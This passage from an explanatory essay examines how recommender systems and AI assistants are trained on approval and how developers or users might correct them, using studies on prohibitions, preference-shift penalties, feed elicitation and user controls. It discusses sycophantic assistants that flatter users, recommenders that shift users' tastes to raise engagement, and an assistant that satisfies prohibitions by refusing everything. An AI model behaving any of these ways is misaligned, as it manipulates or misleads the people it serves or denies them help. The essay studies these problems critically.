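Developers can also replace the raters with written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that such lists work best when they consist of prohibitions. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they plan to do, so no set of comparisons can fully capture it. A model trained on comparisons can easily learn to agree with the user instead. But a model needs to know little about the user's tastes to check whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon. Each new prohibition rules out more bad answers, and Cheng thinks that with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers will be roughly acceptable.

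The argument works best for errors that someone can check. Cheng cites experiments in which models penalized only for wrong answers in mathematics did as well as models trained by standard methods. But many prohibitions depend on context as much as preferences do. "Don't cause harm" and "don't deceive" can conflict when a frightened patient asks about her chances. An assistant could also obey nearly every prohibition by refusing every request, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone will still need positive feedback.

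The evidence on sycophancy is also weaker than the paper suggests. Cheng cites the study by Sharma and colleagues in saying that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but that study found Claude sycophantic too. Written rules can also call for flattery directly, as the Meta study's guideline for "social harmony" did. Still, that guideline set a goal, so it does not contradict Cheng's preference for prohibitions.

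Whoever writes the principles sets the standard. The main advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them. A critic can object to a sentence about social harmony much more easily than to a pattern hidden in 15,000 comparisons.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch, which adds another kind of check. The company also plans to let some volunteers try new models before release. Such a veto can catch faults that the reward doesn't account for, and the model can't learn to exploit a judgement that plays no part in its training. That protection weakens if the company keeps adjusting a model until the testers approve, because their approval then becomes another target.

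The testers don't represent the public. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who have absorbed its published guidelines for how models should behave, and it admits that their work involves "judgment and taste". In April 2025, their taste would have been a better guide than the A/B test, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that would be true.

### A penalty for changing people

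Agreement penalties and quality scores apply to one answer or post at a time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to limit what a recommender does to its users over many rounds. They score each choice in three ways and add up the results:

value to the user as she is now + value to the user as she was at the start + value to the user as she would be after random recommendations

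Normal engagement training uses only the first term. The other two remove the incentive to make a person easier to satisfy, because her earlier self and the self she would have been with less influence would dislike the result.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes could drift. The table shows the average total score of each recommender by each standard.

| Recommender | Users' current tastes | Their original tastes | Their tastes after random recommendations |
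|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to make them more predictable. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced long-term engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper treats this as a slight loss, but a company might consider it more serious.

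A real company can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty, although it overrated the one without. Such estimates could let a company reject a harmful recommender before any user encounters it. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulating users would help a recommender meet its objective, and it can't show how often manipulation helps on real platforms.

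The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the accuracy of the predictions. If the baseline is the user's original tastes, the penalty discourages a recommender from introducing her to a hobby she would come to love. A baseline of random recommendations allows some natural change, but it isn't neutral because it reflects whatever people have posted, so a random feed on a service full of angry politics would be angry too. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. Carroll and colleagues present their baselines as cautious starting points and expect them to penalize some harmless changes. Designers using the method must still decide which changes in a person count as natural.

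### Are some values impossible to add to the objective?

Lerman doubts that better objectives will be enough. In Lerman's view, a company can't protect stable preferences or a diversity of views by adding them as terms to an engagement objective, because the feedback loop between people and algorithms erodes them. Protecting them requires limits on optimization, particularly on that loop.

This claim is too strong if taken literally. The agreement penalty starts as a limit on the assistant, which may not endorse false beliefs more often than before. Shapira and colleagues prove that adding the right term to the objective has exactly the same effect. Carroll and colleagues also added terms to the objective in their simulation, which made preferences more stable.

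But the right size for a term can change once a system is in use. Suppose a developer sets the agreement penalty at 0.41, and raters later become so used to agreeable assistants that they choose endorsement 70 per cent of the time instead of 60. At s = 5, an assistant trained on the new ratings with the old penalty would endorse the false belief 80 per cent of the time. A rule against releasing any assistant that endorses it more than 30 per cent of the time would still block this one. Companies can also trade off a term against other goals more easily than a limit. Facebook halved the scores of posts it judged harmful, but posts with enormous scores could still stay at the top of the feed. A cap on scores would have prevented this.

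Some limits also protect a value without anyone having to measure it. In the original 60–40 example, an assistant optimized only to s = 1 endorses the false belief 39 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent at s = 10, and the developer needs no detector. But such a limit blocks improvements too. Where raters prefer corrections, stopping early leaves the assistant less truthful than heavier optimization would make it.

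Lerman offers no experiment comparing limits with added terms. The case for limits is strongest where a value is hard to measure and the damage is hard to undo, as with changes in what people want. It is weaker for faults that developers can identify directly, such as a system agreeing that a wrong sum is right, because a penalty can target those faults without affecting other behaviour. Limits don't remove the designer's values either, as Lerman recognizes, since somebody has to choose the 30 per cent ceiling. But the public can understand and argue about that ceiling more easily than a penalty of 0.41.

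## Do fixes that leave the decision to the user work?

A designer who doesn't want to set the standard can let users set it, by asking what they would ideally like to see, giving them controls, or letting them pick a different feed or kind of assistant. These are the least paternalistic fixes, but they depend on people using them and asking for something they would still want after thinking about it.

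### Asking for ideals

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 52 social media posts of news articles to 898 people. Participants rated how much they would actually want to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these answers to train models that predict both ratings for a new person from that person's reactions to other posts.

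In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the posts, and the system recommended one of the other ten articles. Depending on the group, it recommended the article it predicted the person would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the researchers could measure their reactions to it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

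| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. People also said they would pay 19 per cent more a month for the ideal-preference service.

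Some of this gain may come from how the questions were asked, because someone who says she would ideally read about saving money will probably also say that reading about it did her good, whether or not she saves any. The answers about willingness to pay and to return are harder to explain that way, but they were hypothetical, and the increase in willingness to return was small. The drop in enjoyment could also matter more outside the study, where people aren't paid to finish the article. Khambatta and colleagues accept that neither approach is better in every respect, and that companies paid for engagement may resist the change.

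People may also not know what to ask for. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often can't explain their preferences. They know they like one plate of nachos better than another, but not how they reached that judgment.

### Interviewing people about their feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to help people work out what to ask for. They had 400 Americans describe, in their own words, a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed about half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The others got written advice on what to consider and wrote a second description themselves. The system built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds.

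Of the people interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 29 per cent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 per cent had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33 per cent preferring the second feed and 28 per cent the first. Participants liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50 per cent in the feeds from their first descriptions.

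An earlier version of the study, with 102 people, found almost no overall advantage for the interview feed, which 40 per cent preferred, while 38 per cent preferred the original. People's preferences were stronger in both directions than among those who got written advice. Before the main study, the researchers told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail and had people rate how much each wish mattered. The benefit may therefore depend on how good the interview is.

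Individual cases help explain both outcomes. One sports fan forgot to say which sports and got a feed that was mostly soccer, until the interview established that the fan wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. In the earlier study, someone who mainly wanted positive posts got a long description of an interest in fashion, and preferred the original feed because it was more positive. The interviewer had recorded real interests but given them too much weight.

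The interviewer can also influence the wishes it records. Participants often adopted its suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Those who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings to the feed based on their first description. Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session, so they can't tell whether people would still like these feeds a month later. They also didn't compare either feed with an ordinary engagement-ranked one.

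### How many people use controls?

Few people use the controls they are given over how a feed is ranked. At the 2024 workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms said that at most a few per cent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Research at Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of its algorithmic feed at between 1 and 10 per cent. Some people don't know the controls exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44 per cent had never heard of the "Not interested" button.

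Low use doesn't prove either that people are content with what they get or that they have given up. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal Meta document, from a court case, that compares two default settings for hiding the number of likes on posts. When users had to opt in, 0.72 per cent hid the numbers. When Meta hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The default made a large difference, but about two-thirds of people apparently changed the setting when they disliked it. A platform can also ask people directly. One platform at the workshop had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through methods such as prompts and more visible buttons.

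### Do the controls change what people see?

Liu and colleagues used automated accounts to test whether YouTube's buttons can remove unwanted recommendations. Each account watched videos on one topic until its homepage filled up with them, then tried the buttons. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on average. On the pages where people watch videos, neither the viewing history nor the buttons had much effect on what YouTube suggested next, so people who follow those suggestions from one video to another have less control than people who start from the homepage.

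Instagram now goes further with its "Your Algorithm" page, which lists the interests that Meta's system has inferred and lets users remove them or add their own in plain words. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the page works, reports that 393 users rated about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests as accurate. For 41 per cent of the interests they rejected, the system had made the same mistake as Kleinberg's party host with the crisps, inferring an interest from things people had watched but were not interested in.

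When people declare new interests, Instagram shows them at least one matching video that same day for 79.6 per cent of those interests on average. People press "like" on 11.55 per cent of the videos that match their declared interests and on 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations. But they skip the matching videos slightly more often and spend 10 per cent less time on them.

This comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and the two sets of videos may differ in other ways, but the pattern is similar to Khambatta's, with more approval and less engagement. A system that ranked only by viewing time would tend to push out the videos people had asked for. Meta counteracts this by searching for matching videos, raising their scores and reserving some of the top positions for them. When Guo and colleagues removed all these measures for randomly chosen users, the share of new interests that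 got a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points. This control works because Meta lets it override part of the usual ranking.

Meta also decides what users can ask for. In June 2026 it extended "Your Algorithm" to Instagram's main feed, but Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people couldn't use it to see more posts from accounts they follow. The late-night viewer of repair videos could remove furniture repair from her list, but she couldn't use a list of interests to say that she wants to stop watching at eleven. Guo and colleagues give no figure for how many people edit their lists.

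### A legal right to another feed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A company can meet this requirement with an option that few people will ever notice. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, Meta put the alternative feeds on Facebook and Instagram behind a logo, and people who chose them lost direct access to features such as private messages.

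The group sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered two changes, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes. Meta had to make the other feed easy to reach on the homepage, in short videos and in comments. It also had to remember the user's choice instead of returning to the profiled feed whenever she reopened the app or moved around in it. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory (2026), and lost its appeal on 11 March, as Bits of Freedom (2026) reports.

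Most Dutch users of the two apps can now choose between a feed based on Meta's profile of them and a chronological one from accounts they follow. That makes the profile-based feed easier to refuse, but we can't tell from the ruling how many people will switch or whether they'll be better off. The algorithm also still influences the chronological feed, which includes any accounts it led the user to follow.

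Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that anyone can adopt. Popowski and colleagues report that by September 2025 there were tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Adopting a feed takes much less effort than describing one, but it replaces the company's judgement with the builder's. That is an improvement if the user knows what the builder was trying to do and can easily leave. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people could keep separate feeds for purposes such as news, friends and entertainment. This would suit someone who wants different things at different times, although they would still have to open the right feed.

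### What it takes to teach a feed

People who never open a settings page can still influence a feed by accepting some suggestions and refusing others. Shirali calculates how patient they must be for this to work. In the earlier example, a listener wants calm music while she works, but the service earns more by suggesting a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she values a calm song at 1 and one of the singer's songs at 0.8, and that the service starts with the singer because most other listeners do want those songs.

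If the listener refuses the first suggestion, she loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later one. It takes four later suggestions to make up the loss, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five suggestions ahead, counting the first. In general, her horizon has to be longer than

value of a calm song / (value of a calm song − value of a singer's song)

If the singer's songs were worth 0.95, she would need to look more than 20 suggestions ahead. The better the tempting option, the harder it is to justify refusing, even though accepting it every time leaves her slightly worse off.

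A button that signals disinterest makes this easier. Without it, her best way to signal is to refuse the singer's songs altogether. With it, she can press the button and still listen to some of them while the service learns what she wants. The required horizon becomes

(value of a calm song − value of a singer's song × t + cost of pressing) / (value of a calm song − value of a singer's song)

where t is how long she listens when she starts calm music, divided by how long she listens when she starts the singer's. The table assumes that pressing the button costs her 0.05.

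| Value of a singer's song | Minutes per listen (singer, calm) | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20, 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 20, 16 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 20, 5 | 20 | 16.3 |
| 0.95 | 20, 16 | 20 | 5.8 |

The button helps a lot when both kinds of music keep her listening for about the same time. It helps much less when the singer keeps her listening four times as long, which is when she most needs help.

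The model also probably understates how hard it is to teach the service. It assumes that the service starts with accurate information about how each kind of listener behaves, so one refusal can be enough to identify which kind she is. If that took ten refusals, a listener who values the singer's songs at 0.8 would have to look more than 50 suggestions ahead. She may also enjoy the singer once she stops work, so even a preference the service inferred correctly in the afternoon would be wrong by the evening.

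Listeners with common tastes can avoid most of this work. If enough people want calm music, the service has reason to suggest it before a listener has refused anything. The work is left mainly to people who want something different from what similar users want.

### Choosing how an assistant behaves

Shirali applies the same model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that always affirms what its user says may keep her talking longer but delay her progress. She may then have to end some rewarding conversations to show that she wants something else. Letting her state that preference in advance would be simpler.

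ChatGPT has offered personality settings that let users make it friendlier or more candid. These settings may change an answer's style more than its content. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a neutral tone didn't protect people from the effects of approval, so a brisk assistant that approves of everything could do as much damage as a gushing one.

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose letting users choose the model's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. They also want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being.

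Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who rarely answers her messages is interested in her. A concierge might tell her each time that the other person is probably busy. Each answer could be right, but over several weeks they may keep her from accepting that the person is probably not interested. A coach could point out that she has asked the same question many times. Under the proposal, it would have to explain briefly why it was pushing back, based on the evidence or on goals she had stated, and she could overrule it or change its role.

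Anderson and colleagues argue that a menu of roles won't be enough if developers still train the underlying model to win immediate approval, because the training would work against the role. They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress. These answers would be slow to collect and biased towards people who reply, and collecting them carelessly would be intrusive. Anderson and colleagues did not test the proposal, so nobody can yet say whether many people would choose the coach, or keep it after it annoyed them.

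### What if someone chooses flattery?

Some people will read the descriptions and ask for an assistant that praises them. If they understand the choice and it affects only them, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop them. A nervous singer who wants to hear before an audition that she'll be wonderful knows she is asking for encouragement, and a friend would probably give it.

A permanent setting for flattering answers is harder to defend, because it affects the evidence a user would rely on when deciding whether to keep it. If she later asks the same assistant whether her business plan is sound, she may mistake the praise for an honest assessment. Some participants in Cheng's experiments described flattering answers as objective or fair, so a label on a settings page may not keep her choice informed months later.

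A sensible compromise would be to let users choose warmth and encouragement, but have the assistant say when its praise isn't an assessment and still correct factual mistakes that matter. Anderson and colleagues similarly want to keep emotional support separate from endorsement. Some users would object that they had asked for endorsement too. Withholding it takes less away from them than forcing criticism on them would, but the developer is still making a decision for them.

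The case for respecting a user's choice is much weaker when the choice could harm someone else. A user who asks to be told she was right in a quarrel can accept the risk to herself of being wrong, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of the person she may then refuse to apologize to.

### Where user choice falls short

Even the best set of options needs a default, as Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria does, and most people will keep the default. Offering a coach in a menu does little for users who never open the menu, who may include the people who most need a coach.

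European regulators don't treat letting users choose another feed as enough either. In November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding concerns runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, which the system recommends based on what a user watched before. The finding rests on the company's duties to assess and reduce risks, which are separate from the right to a feed without profiling and also protect people who never use that right.

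People's requests can be partisan or mistaken. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the new feed contained less from political opponents. A system that follows instructions well may show posts about a miracle cancer cure to someone who asks for them. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that feeds built by users could also shut out news altogether.

A student who would prefer a campus without TikTok can't get one by changing her own settings, because her classmates would still be using it. Custom feeds can even create new ways to hurt people while giving their users what they chose. Popowski and colleagues warn that someone could build a public feed that collects posts by members of a vulnerable group and directs hostile attention to accounts that had almost no audience before. As a partial remedy, they propose a privacy setting that would let people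 visit and follow an account but stop software from collecting its posts.
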